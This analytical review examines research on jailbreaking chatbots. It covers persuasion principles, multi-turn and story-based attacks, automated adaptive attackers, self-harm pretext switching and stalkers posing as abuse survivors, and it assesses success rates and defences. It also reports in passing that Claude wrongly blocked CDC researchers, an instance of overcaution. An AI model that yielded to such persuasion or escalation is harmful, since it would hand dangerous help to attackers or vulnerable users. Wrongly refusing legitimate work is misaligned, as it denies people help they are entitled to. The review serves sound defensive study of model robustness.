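Accounts of the research have blurred this distinction. Dolan writes that the controls in the preliminary study simply asked for the prohibited action, and Meincke and colleagues describe the control as "a simple request without persuasion" on the page where they present the study. Plain requests succeeded 18.8% of the time for the insult and 0.7% for the drug, but a reader of either description would think the rate was 33.4%.

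### Commitment takes two messages

Commitment had the largest effect in the main study, and it is the only principle whose published example there needs two messages. The user asks about a related substance, receives a full answer, and then asks about the restricted one. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. It is a very short multi-turn attack, and much longer conversations can build on the same idea.

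The control for commitment had only one message, so the two versions differ in more than commitment. Perhaps any earlier exchange would have made the model more compliant. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) provides some evidence against that. Jordan tested nine models, including the three from the Wharton study, on 60 questions that asked for a negative verdict about a real institution, such as which company in an industry is the most complacent. Models often decline such questions, but the questions are far less dangerous than those about drugs.

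In one condition, the user began with a harmless factual question on the same subject, and the model answered it. Compliance with the target question then fell on all nine models, including from 29.8% to 0.3% on Haiku 4.5, from 46.0% to 11.5% on GPT-5 mini and from 14.2% to 3.7% on Gemini 3 Flash. When Jordan repeated the test with requests from public benchmarks, the harmless opening made no difference or raised compliance slightly. An earlier exchange alone is therefore unlikely to explain a 36-point increase in compliance, and the earlier answer probably has to resemble the forbidden one.

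Even then, a tendency in the model to stay consistent with its first answer is only one possible explanation. That answer also gives the model an example of the kind of reply the user expects. The Wharton study can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both could apply whenever the model has answered the easier question.

The size of the effect also varied between models. Jordan reports that commitment raised GPT-5 mini's compliance in the Wharton study from 32.7% to 65.8%. The pooled rate for all three models was 83%, so the other two must have averaged about 92%.

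### Praise and family ties

None of the seven principles is an emotional appeal like the grandma prompt. The closest are liking, which uses warmth and praise toward the model, and unity, which invokes a close relationship. Liking raised compliance by 7 percentage points to 26%, the lowest rate for any persuasive prompt in the study, while unity raised it by 22 points.

One reason may be that praise is easy to recognise. Meincke and colleagues found passages of written reasoning in which the models identified the flattery as an attempt to win them over. Meincke and Dan Shapiro told Dolan that compliance collapses when a newer model detects a tactic. A family tie may be less conspicuous because it looks like a fact about the person asking. It may also work without any emotional effect if the model treats a relative as less likely than a stranger to have a harmful purpose.

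The results for unity also varied widely. Knowledge at Wharton describes a case in which Haiku 4.5's compliance rose from 6% to 66% when the person asking was a sister instead of a stranger. The average lift was 22 points, so compliance must have risen far less for many other combinations of model and substance. Neither principle is very informative about the appeals to distress that Miao and colleagues isolated.

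### The choice of substances

The team had a good reason to exclude substances that the models always refused or always helped with. Persuasion can't raise compliance that is already at 100%, and if a refusal is firm enough, no realistic number of conversations will reveal a small effect. Choosing requests between those extremes makes the experiment more sensitive, but the 16-point increase then applies to borderline requests and does not predict what persuasion would achieve with the requests that developers guard most heavily.

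A pilot with GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o mini, gives some idea of what the selection leaves out. Meincke and colleagues tested seven requests with each of seven principles, for a total of 49 cases. In 12 cases, the control prompt succeeded every time. In another ten, neither the control nor the persuasive prompt ever succeeded. In the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. If compliance stayed at 100% in the first 12 cases, persuasion raised the average across all 49 by about 6 percentage points.

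The selection also affects how much persuasion matters to an attacker. The models sometimes helped with these substances without any persuasion, so a user could just ask again. At 47% per try, two plain requests in separate conversations could succeed at least once up to 72% of the time. That is a higher rate than any persuasion principle except commitment and social proof achieved in one conversation.

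### Why the principles can't be ranked

Meincke and colleagues warn against reading their results as a general ranking of the principles, because the effects depended heavily on the wording. Authority raised compliance by about 65 points in their study of GPT-4o mini but by 10 points in the main study, while social proof raised it by 11 points in the first and 19 in the second. The models, prompts and requests all differed between the two studies, so the changes can't be attributed to the principles themselves.

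Commitment ranked first in both Wharton studies, but not on any of the six models that Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam tested. They used the name for a different technique. They expressed each principle in the wording of a single message, so their version of commitment did not include an earlier request that the model had granted.

Running 126,000 conversations does not remove this difficulty, because the team wrote only one pair of prompts for each principle. The conversations measure the effects of those seven pairs very precisely but provide less evidence about other ways of expressing the same principles. For a similar experiment, Jordan calculated that running each of 60 questions ten times instead of once reduced the margin of error for Claude Opus 5 from 12.9 points to 8.6. Using 60 questions instead of ten, with ten runs each, reduced it from 19.4 to 8.7.

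Compliance rose in all seven pairs of prompts, which is still some evidence that persuasion works. If each pair had been equally likely to raise or lower compliance, the chance of that result would have been one in 128. But the team had refined its prompts. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that obvious time pressure did not work on newer models, so they had to make it less conspicuous. A user's first attempt might therefore do worse than the prompts in the study, and an obvious one could backfire.

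### Small models and large ones

Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash are the smaller, cheaper models in their families. The Wharton team describes susceptibility to persuasion as a property of language models in general, because models from three competing companies all showed it. This is good evidence that the effect is not peculiar to one company's training, but weaker evidence about larger models, which the study did not include.

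Jordan found that models from the same company can react in opposite ways to the same persuasion technique. The main experiment tested the door-in-the-face technique, in which the user makes an excessive request, is refused, and then asks for something smaller. This raised compliance with the smaller request from 29.3% to 65.8% on Opus 5, but lowered it from 29.8% to 13.8% on Haiku 4.5. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash showed no clear change, while compliance on Google's larger Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. These results don't contradict the Wharton findings, because door-in-the-face is not one of the seven principles and Jordan's questions were mild. But they make it risky to infer how Opus will respond to persuasion from how Haiku responds.

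The two Wharton studies are also hard to compare. The average increase in compliance from persuasion fell from 39 points to 16. Meincke and colleagues suggest that reasoning models are more resistant and that the earlier study used an easier request, the insult. The second explanation does not fit their data, because persuasion in the earlier study increased compliance by 38 points for the drug request and 39 for the insult. Reasoning may have helped, but the new study also changed the models, prompts, substances and grading. Running the same three models with reasoning switched off would be a better test of its effect.

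### "Parahuman" behaviour

Meincke and colleagues call the models "parahuman", meaning that the models act in ways that closely resemble human motivation and behaviour. The term does not imply that a model has feelings. The team suggests that models learn these patterns from human writing and from the human feedback used in training.

The effects fit the term, since persuasion moved the models in the same direction it tends to move people. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan about another observation that fits. Telling a model that a survey of people favoured complying made it more likely to comply, but attributing the survey to AI systems had no effect.

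The size of the effects fits less well. Meincke and colleagues note that the increases in the preliminary study were about ten times as large as those typical of social science experiments. Few people who refused to answer a question 99% of the time would answer it almost every time after a polite remark about humanity, as GPT-4o mini did.

Some of the prompts also gave the model different information about the request. In the published example for social proof, both versions present the subject as common in university courses, and the persuasive one adds that students often look into it. That addition could serve as evidence that the information is less dangerous, and so affect the model's response without any social pressure. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need to vary how many people do something while keeping constant what their behaviour implies about the risk.

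## Harmful requests spread over several turns

Commitment, the most effective principle in the main Wharton study, took two messages. A longer multi-turn attack gives the user two advantages. Earlier messages stay in the text the model reads before each reply, so they can make a harmful request look like part of an innocent discussion. The user also gets more tries, because a refusal doesn't end the conversation. Most published success rates combine the two, although they require different defences. A deployer can limit repeated tries by monitoring accounts, but misleading context requires safeguards that cover the whole conversation.

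### A harmful topic inside a story

In October 2024, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Deceptive Delight*, an early test of a short multi-turn attack of the same name. The attack, which the team devised, places an unsafe topic among harmless ones in a story and develops the story over the following turns. The team wrote 40 unsafe topics about hate, harassment, self-harm, sex, violence and dangerous activities. They prepared five versions of the attack for each topic and ran each version five times on eight models, for a total of 8,000 cases. Plain requests succeeded 5.8% of the time on average, and the attack succeeded 64.6% of the time within three turns.

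Unit 42 switched off the content filters to test the models' own training. The team also withheld the models' names, so outsiders can't check whether the developers have since fixed the problem. A language model graded each reply for harmfulness and quality on scales up to 5, and a 3 on both counted as a success. Zeng and colleagues accepted only a 5 for harmfulness, so some of these successes would have failed their test.

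Extra tries alone can't explain the increase, because three independent plain requests with a 5.8% chance each would succeed at least once only about 16% of the time. The story must therefore have weakened the safeguards, but it may not have needed several turns. Unit 42 did not report a single-message version of the attack, and the grandma prompt had already combined fiction with a forbidden request in one message.

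The average harmfulness score rose by 21% from the second turn to the third, and the quality score, which measured relevance and detail, rose by 33%. The third message asked specifically about the unsafe topic, so the more pointed question could explain the rise as easily as the longer conversation. A fourth turn did not clearly increase either score, and on some models both fell slightly. Unit 42 suggests that the conversation by then contained enough unsafe text to trigger the safeguards.

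### Human attackers

Two months earlier, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI had people attack models protected by published defences. The people could use several turns, and they succeeded more often than automated attacks that sent a single message. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, put the human success rate at over 70% on standard tests.

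The result is a reason for caution about defences that researchers have tested only against automated single messages. It is weaker evidence about the effect of conversation length, because the comparison changed both the attacker and the number of turns. A person who improves the wording after each refusal might also outperform the automated attacks while starting a new conversation every time.

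### Cisco's tests of commercial models

In July 2026, Constantin reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that researchers at the networking company Cisco had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They got it within five turns by gradually steering the conversation around the models' restrictions. According to the headline, attack success rates reached 88%.

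That figure matches the highest rate in a broader Cisco report from May and does not appear to be a success rate for questions about biological weapons. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) found that 88.3% of multi-turn attacks succeeded against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off. The attacks covered many kinds of forbidden request, and the report's text gives no separate rate for biological weapons. Grok is also not among the three products that Constantin names as having given such information.

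The July account shows that a gradual conversation can get past the safeguards on those products, but not how often. Constantin gives no rates by model for the biological questions and no success rate for asking them directly. The article also reports that Claude wrongly blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

In the much more detailed May report, Conley and Chang tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single messages and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The attacks used five main strategies: role play, misdirection, splitting information into pieces, reframing a refused request, and gradual escalation.

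The table gives results for nine of the models. The last column gives an upper bound for simple repetition, calculated by applying the formula for repeated tries to the single-message rate and assuming that a multi-turn attack allowed five messages.

| Model | Single message | Multi-turn attack | Most that five separate single messages could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | 88% |
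| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | 75% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | 99% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | 10% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | 88% |

The other four Claude models had multi-turn rates between 13.0% and 16.2%, and OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano were at 12.2% and 12.6%.

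On these assumptions, only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 have multi-turn rates clearly above what repetition could achieve. Repetition could explain nearly all of the increase on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok without reasoning. But five messages per attack is a guess. Conley and Chang describe an attack as an interactive attempt in which the attacker can adapt across turns, and they count about 4.8 attacks per conversation. If each "attack" was one message in a longer conversation, the number of tries already matches, and the increases need an explanation other than repetition.

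The success rate per attack also doesn't determine how many conversations contained at least one success. Claude Opus 4.5 faced 4.8 attacks per conversation, so its 11.2% rate could mean that anywhere from 11% to about 54% of conversations contained a successful attack.

### What the single messages were

The single messages in Cisco's test were also jailbreaks, with disguises such as impersonation and paraphrase, and Cisco selected the set partly for high success rates. The test therefore compares two kinds of jailbreak and doesn't show how much either improved on a plain request.

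The two sets also seem to contain different kinds of requests. Conley and Chang break down the single-message results by content such as hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. Their categories for multi-turn attacks include murder, bomb threats, branded content and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. Multi-turn success rates ranged from 3.7% for bomb threats to 61.3% for murder, so the choice of requests could greatly change a model's overall rate. Those two categories contained only 54 and 75 attacks across all 15 models, too few to compare individual models.

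All three of Amazon's Nova models did much better against multi-turn attacks than against single messages. But an attacker with several turns can start with the same single message, so extra turns should not make the attacker less successful at the same task. The requests, the techniques or the grading must have differed between the two tests. Whatever lowered the attack success rate on the Nova models could also have raised or lowered it on the other models.

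The grading is hard to assess because Conley and Chang took their success labels from an existing Cisco dataset and don't say how many came from people and how many from software, or how often the graders disagreed. They also tested the models without the system prompts and filters that a deployer might add. Unit 42 had also tested without filters. Conley and Chang did not test Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which other testers have since examined.

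The comparison between the two versions of Grok is more reliable because it used the same model and the same tests. Switching on reasoning cut the multi-turn success rate from 88.3% to 43.5% and the single-message rate from 34.2% to 24.0%. The Wharton team suspected that reasoning made newer models harder to persuade but had no such comparison. Cisco's result supports that idea for one model. It also means that a deployer can greatly change a product's safety with a setting that users may never see.

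In Cisco's test, gradual escalation was the least successful of the five strategies, with an average success rate of 20.0%, and role play was the most successful, at 29.9%. Role play is also among the strategies that least depend on a long conversation, because an attacker can use it in a single message.

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) reports higher rates from Cisco's earlier test of eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*, multi-turn attacks succeeded between 25.9% and 92.8% of the time, two to ten times as often as single messages. Google's model was the most resistant, while Mistral, Llama and Qwen were among the more susceptible. In the later test of commercial models, however, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the second-highest multi-turn rate of the 15 models, so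 a developer's name is a poor guide to how a particular model will perform.

Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reports that Conley and Chang also found that developers whose public statements emphasised their models' growing power tended to have wider gaps between single-message and multi-turn results than those that emphasised safety. The comparison covers only five companies and uses two unmatched sets of attacks, so it is weak evidence about the companies' priorities. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI did not immediately respond to the publication's requests for comment on the May report. Constantin's article includes no replies from the companies to Cisco's biological findings.

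### The same request with and without a history

Kumarappan and Mujoo tested the effect of conversation history. They used GPT-5 to help build 1,500 five-message conversations, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content. Each began with mild questions and ended with a harmful request. They sent each full conversation to seven models, then only its final message in a new conversation. The difference between the two success rates measures how much the earlier messages contributed.

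Gemini 1.5 Flash graded the replies, and people reviewed the uncertain cases. In a validation check, the model's grades matched human judgments 98% of the time.

| Model | Illegal activities, final message only | Illegal activities, with history | Offensive content, final message only | Offensive content, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
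| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Conversation history raised the success rate most for illegal activities on GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, by about 32 points. Across the five OpenAI models, it added an average of 19 points for illegal activities but only about one point for offensive content, where it lowered the rate on two models. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused almost everything with or without the history.

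In both conditions, the final message kept its cover story, such as a claim that the user was studying crime for work. For offensive content, that message alone succeeded at least 71% of the time on every OpenAI model, so the four earlier messages could add little. The study didn't test the same requests without a cover story, so it can't show how much the cover story contributed.

The earlier messages in a conversation introduce the subject and supply context, and the model's own answers provide examples of cooperation. Any of these could affect the next reply, and Kumarappan and Mujoo did not test them separately. To find out whether length alone mattered, they would have needed an equally long conversation about something unrelated.

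Other evidence suggests that length alone does not make a jailbreak more effective. Jordan found that a harmless opening question on the same subject lowered compliance with requests for negative verdicts. In pilot tests, Kumarappan and Mujoo found that more mentions of the sensitive subject led to more refusals, which fits the lack of improvement in Unit 42's fourth turn. A longer conversation gives a model more context that might mislead it, but also more chances to detect the harmful goal.

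Kumarappan and Mujoo propose a defence called "pretext stripping", in which the safeguards also check the final message without the history. On GPT-4o Mini this could stop most of the successful attacks involving illegal activities, because only 0.7% of the final messages worked alone. It would help less on GPT-4o, which answered 27.4% of them without the history. It would also not help when the last message looks harmless on its own and the harm comes from combining the answers.

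### Adapting the persuasion to the model

Kumarappan and Mujoo's conversations followed a fixed script, whereas a persistent attacker would adapt each message to the model's replies. Two other projects automated this kind of adaptation.

*Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems* (Liu and Lin, December 2025) describes an attack that begins with harmless questions meant to reveal a model's personality-like tendencies. The attacker then chooses a form of psychological pressure to suit those tendencies, such as intimidation, gaslighting or peer pressure, and plans a conversation around it. The attack succeeded 88.1% of the time on average, on models including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2 Flash.

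To justify matching the pressure to the model, Liu and Lin instructed GPT-4 to adopt 11 personas and tested several kinds of manipulation on each. Success depended on the combination of persona and manipulation. For example, a persona low in conscientiousness was especially susceptible to intimidation by an authority. Because the researchers assigned these personas, the experiment shows that role play changes how GPT-4 responds to pressure, but it doesn't establish that an ordinary model has a stable personality with weaknesses of its own.

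Their procedure checks every reply and stops at the first one that counts as a jailbreak. That is a reasonable model of an attacker, who needs to succeed only once, but it gives the attack a chance to succeed at every turn and the grader more chances to make a mistake.

In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to persuade a target model to give harmful help. Before each message, the attacking model writes a private analysis of how the target interpreted the previous tactic. It then selects one of 40 persuasion techniques and writes the message. The target sees only this message. A classifier scores the target's reply from 0 to 1 for harmful help, and the attacking model learns through reinforcement learning, which uses those scores to reward successful behaviour.

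The private analysis is based on a theory in consumer psychology. People who recognise a sales tactic interpret the message differently, so a skilled persuader changes approach. The Wharton team saw something similar when models identified flattery in their written reasoning. Across four target models, the trained attacker succeeded 87.3% of the time on average, more than any of the single-message and multi-turn methods Feng and colleagues tried. Based on tests of the design, they attribute part of the improvement to the analysis and part to an extra reward for succeeding early.

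That reward encourages the attacking model to open with a message that might work immediately, instead of preparing over several turns. Some of its successes may therefore need only one message. The success rate after the first message would be a better baseline for judging the later turns than the results of a different attack.

Feng and colleagues also found that different techniques broke different models, much as Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam had found with single messages. They conjecture that one of the four targets is rationalist, one is credibility-driven, one depends on a single type of narrative, and one is broadly persuadable. The trained attacker chose the techniques, so the patterns may reflect its tendencies as well as the targets' weaknesses. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam avoided that problem by giving every model the same prompts.

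### Matching the number of tries

A fair test of conversation history would use the same harmful requests, the same attacker and the same number of messages in every condition. If the limit is k messages, three conditions would distinguish between the possible explanations.

| Condition | What could raise the success rate |
|---|---|
| k plain requests, each in a new conversation | Repetition |
| k reworded requests, each in a new conversation | Repetition and learning from refusals |
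| k messages in one conversation | Repetition, learning from refusals and conversation history |

The difference between the first and second conditions would show how much rewording helps the attacker, and the difference between the second and third would show how much conversation history adds. Researchers would have to grade every reply by the same standard and stop at the first success in all three conditions or in none. They would also need the same rule for combining partial answers, since an attacker can put together pieces from separate conversations as well as from one.

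In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built a benchmark that works like the second condition. An attacking model reads the target's earlier replies and changes its approach. The target starts afresh each time, so any success in later rounds must come from extra tries or better wording. On the first try alone, the success rate was between 0% and 1%. The benchmark's 21 scenarios concern AI agents that handle outside content, including prompt injection, so its rates don't transfer directly to jailbreaks of chat models.

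Kumarappan and Mujoo's results show how much it could matter to compare attacks that use the same number of messages. Their attack uses four messages to prepare and makes the harmful request once, in the fifth. An attacker could instead send that fifth message in five new conversations. For requests about illegal activities, the formula for repeated tries gives the highest success rate this could reach.

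| Model | One full conversation | Most that five separate final messages could reach |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 33.5% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 59.4% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 43.9% | 82% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 24.1% | 46% |

On GPT-4o Mini, the conversation history clearly did more than repeating the last message could have. On the other three models, repeating the last message might have worked better than the full conversation. The real success rates for repetition could be much lower, and only an experiment could measure them.

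Sending the same harmful request in five separate messages is also easier to detect than preparing the conversation first. The safeguards have five chances to catch the request, and an account monitor can link the messages even if each one starts a new conversation. The prepared conversation contains one openly harmful request after several milder questions, so a monitor that counts flagged messages has less to detect.

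## Personal stories in requests about self-harm and stalking

Kumarappan and Mujoo's conversations began with mild questions and ended with a harmful request. Two researchers at Northeastern University reversed that order. Their simulated user first tells the chatbot that they intend to hurt themselves. After the chatbot refuses to provide information, the user gives a different reason for wanting it.

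The story a user opens with in a request about self-harm or stalking may be true. With self-harm, the danger is greatest when the distress is real, so taking the user at their word is a reason for more caution. Most emotional jailbreaks, by contrast, are dangerous because the story is false, as when someone invents a grandmother to get instructions for a weapon.

### The Northeastern study

Schoene and Canca (2025), in *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, tested six chatbot products with two scripts, one about self-harm and one about suicide. Each script opened with a plain request that made the user's intention clear. Later messages played down that intention, reframed the question as academic or hypothetical, and asked for more detail. The researchers wrote the scripts by hand and refined them on several models. They adjusted the wording slightly for some products and stopped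 early when a product kept refusing.

The products first responded to the stated intention by pointing the user towards help. The table shows whether the safeguards kept working for the rest of the script.

| Product | Self-harm script | Suicide script |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, paid | Failed | Failed |
| ChatGPT-4o, free | Held | Held |
| Perplexity AI | Failed | Failed |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | Failed | Held |
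| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Failed | Held |
| Pi AI | Held | Held |

Four of the six products therefore failed at least one test, although the paper's introduction gives the number as five. The failures varied in severity. The paid version of ChatGPT and Perplexity gave detailed and partly personalised information, which a practising doctor confirmed could lead to lethal harm. Gemini gave overviews but refused to compile a fuller list. Claude gave only general academic information, without explicit methods. Schoene and Canca acknowledge that they set no rigorous threshold for failure, and Claude might have passed under a stricter definition.

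The study also reports only one outcome for each product and script, which isn't enough to calculate a success rate. This makes it hard to explain why the paid version of ChatGPT-4o failed both tests while the free version passed both. The free account switched to another model when it reached its usage limit, so the difference could come from the switch, other settings or chance.

Schoene and Canca conclude that the models disregarded what the user had disclosed. They suggest that a model either fails to retain the first message or gives more weight to the academic purpose, and they consider the first explanation unlikely because the chatbots retained other parts of the conversation. The researchers could have measured the disclosure's effect by also sending the academic question to the same model in a new conversation, with no earlier mention of self-harm. If the model gave less detail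 after the disclosure, then the disclosure had some effect, though too little to stop the model from answering. Equal detail would mean it had no effect.

### A safety response that is hard to undo

Schoene and Canca's main proposal is that some disclosures should trigger a protective response that the user can't easily reverse. They would apply it to imminent threats of suicide, self-harm, partner violence, mass shootings and the use of explosives. They argue that slowing the path from thought to action can prevent impulsive harm. In their scripts, the user never withdrew the original statement or said it was a misunderstanding, yet a new purpose was enough to reopen the subject.

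Schoene and Canca do not specify which statements should trigger the response or what, if anything, could lift it, and developers would need rules for both. They also concede that a user can avoid the trigger by hiding their intention from the start. This is a serious weakness against a calculating attacker, but it matters less for someone who sincerely discloses a crisis and only later looks for a way around the refusal. The proposal therefore protects people in distress better than it prevents jailbreaks in general.

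Schoene and Canca also suggest giving users different access according to verified credentials, so that a clinician could discuss material that a chatbot withholds from the public. But a worried parent or a student writing an essay has no credential to show. Schoene and Canca doubt that a single general-purpose model can yet be safe for vulnerable people, resistant to malicious users and useful to everyone else. Before publication, they sent their results to OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Anthropic, which acknowledged receipt.

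### Long conversations and the changes to ChatGPT

In August 2025, Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who died by suicide in April after extensive interactions with ChatGPT. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"* (Edwards, 2025) reports that OpenAI published a statement on its safeguards soon after the lawsuit became public.

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages over a long period. OpenAI also wrote that its classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of a message and failed to block it.

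Some safeguards in the Northeastern study failed within two or three messages, so conversation length doesn't explain those results. Users can defeat a safeguard quickly by changing the stated purpose of a request, whereas the weakness that OpenAI described develops slowly and may not require any attempt to deceive the model.

Some models, however, become more cautious as a conversation lengthens. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested five models by simulating a user with delusions, 404 Media reported in April 2026, and found this pattern in the models that scored higher on safety. The study doesn't establish how the same models handle suicidal users, but it suggests that developers can prevent models from becoming less careful over time.

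Within weeks, OpenAI announced its first changes in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), saying it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models and give parents controls over teenagers' accounts. In October, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that OpenAI's work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. For conversations about suicide, the share of responses that met OpenAI's standard rose from 77% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI also put the updated model's reliability in long, difficult conversations above 95%.

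OpenAI later made a change that resembles the persistent response Schoene and Canca proposed. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and can use them in a new conversation. A user who mentions suicide in one chat and asks a seemingly innocent question in another may therefore get a more careful answer. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with the summaries and those written without them. This is reassuring about everyday use but less informative about people whom a summary wrongly marks as at risk.

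In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, the May 2026 updates improved safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The announcement gives no starting rates. If the 50% is a relative increase, the share of safe responses for suicide and self-harm was at most 67% before the updates, since a higher share would have risen above 100%. That is far below the 95% reliability reported seven months earlier. The later tests probably used harder conversations, so neither figure indicates how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

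### Tests of teenagers' accounts

Outside testers have found continuing problems, particularly on accounts for minors. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, promising stronger protections and alerts to parents. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by Common Sense Media, used more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT continued to refuse explicit sexual role play. But the testers received no alerts when they openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to parents.

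In November, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published its own tests with simulated children. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that the group judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses harmful. The share rose to 82% when the researchers disguised the risky prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026).

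The doubling suggests that disguises help, but how much they help depends on the number of tries. Three independent tries at a request that succeeds 41% of the time would produce at least one success in about 79% of cases. The 41% is arguably the more troubling result, because a child could get those replies without a jailbreak.

### The lawsuits

OpenAI responded to the Raine family's lawsuit in a November 2025 court filing, denying responsibility for Adam Raine's death and arguing that he had circumvented its safeguards in breach of its terms of use. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. By OpenAI's account, Raine was both in crisis and working around the safeguards, the situation that the Northeastern scripts simulate.

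Other suits have followed. In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). According to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, the claim concerns the chatbot's design.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced coordinated suits on October 14 and that private plaintiffs brought five more complaints around the same time. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the private plaintiffs, says one of its cases concerns the death of a 15-year-old. In November, Oregon also sued, alleging that OpenAI had endangered children and misled parents about ChatGPT's safety. The plaintiffs would have to prove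 all of these allegations. OpenAI's general position in its August 2025 statement was that ChatGPT had layered safeguards, that they had sometimes failed, and that it was working to strengthen them.

### Questions from survivors and stalkers

In requests about stalking, by contrast, the false story is the dangerous one, because someone who wants to spy on a partner can pose as the person being spied on.

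In October 2026, Mehrotra reported in *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts* that chatbots could help stalkers spy on their victims. The study behind the article appears to be *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026), which tested the same chatbots. The team, from New York University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, mainly wanted to know whether chatbots give survivors of abuse good technical advice. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two chatbots built for survivors: Aimee and Ruth, which the US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends.

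The team collected 193 questions from research papers, Reddit and Quora. They marked 54 as potentially adversarial because the person asking seemed to want to commit abuse. They sent each question once, inside a prompt that presented the user as a survivor or as someone asking about their own safety and devices. All four chatbots could assist perpetrators, and Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of the adversarial questions.

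The two-thirds rate is uncertain because it may be based on only six answers. Prakash and colleagues graded all of GPT-4o's answers by hand, but only 49 from each of the other chatbots, including six to adversarial questions. If the rate refers to those six, it means four answers, which is consistent with a true rate from about 22% to 96%. The paper gives no corresponding rate for GPT-4o or Claude and includes no replies from the developers.

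The researchers included the survivor's framing to encourage safer advice, although the news headline also suggests a deliberate attack. The framing unintentionally gave possible abusers a sympathetic cover story. The researchers didn't send the adversarial questions without it, so the study can't show whether the story made the chatbots more compliant. The researchers also told Ruth and Aimee in their prompts to skip the questions they would normally ask first, and those questions might have exposed some abusers.

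Futurism's reporters asked five chatbots for help with stalking without using a survivor's story. Grok complied, while ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI declined and encouraged the user to seek mental healthcare. The requests differed from those in the academic study, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't isolate the effect of the framing either.

The models often served real survivors poorly too. Prakash and colleagues graded 268 answers to questions without apparent abusive intent and found that 86% were inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe to some degree. GPT-4o had the lowest share of unsafe answers, at 54%, and Aimee the highest, at 74%. Many answers didn't warn that a sudden change to a phone or account could alert the abuser and provoke retaliation.

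### Responding when the story may be true

A person in distress and a person feigning it can write the same message, and a chatbot that sees only that message cannot reply to them differently. An invented emotional story may succeed only a few percent of the time, as with the altered forum prompts that Gasmi and colleagues tested, but a rule that blocks all emotional stories also blocks everyone who is telling the truth.

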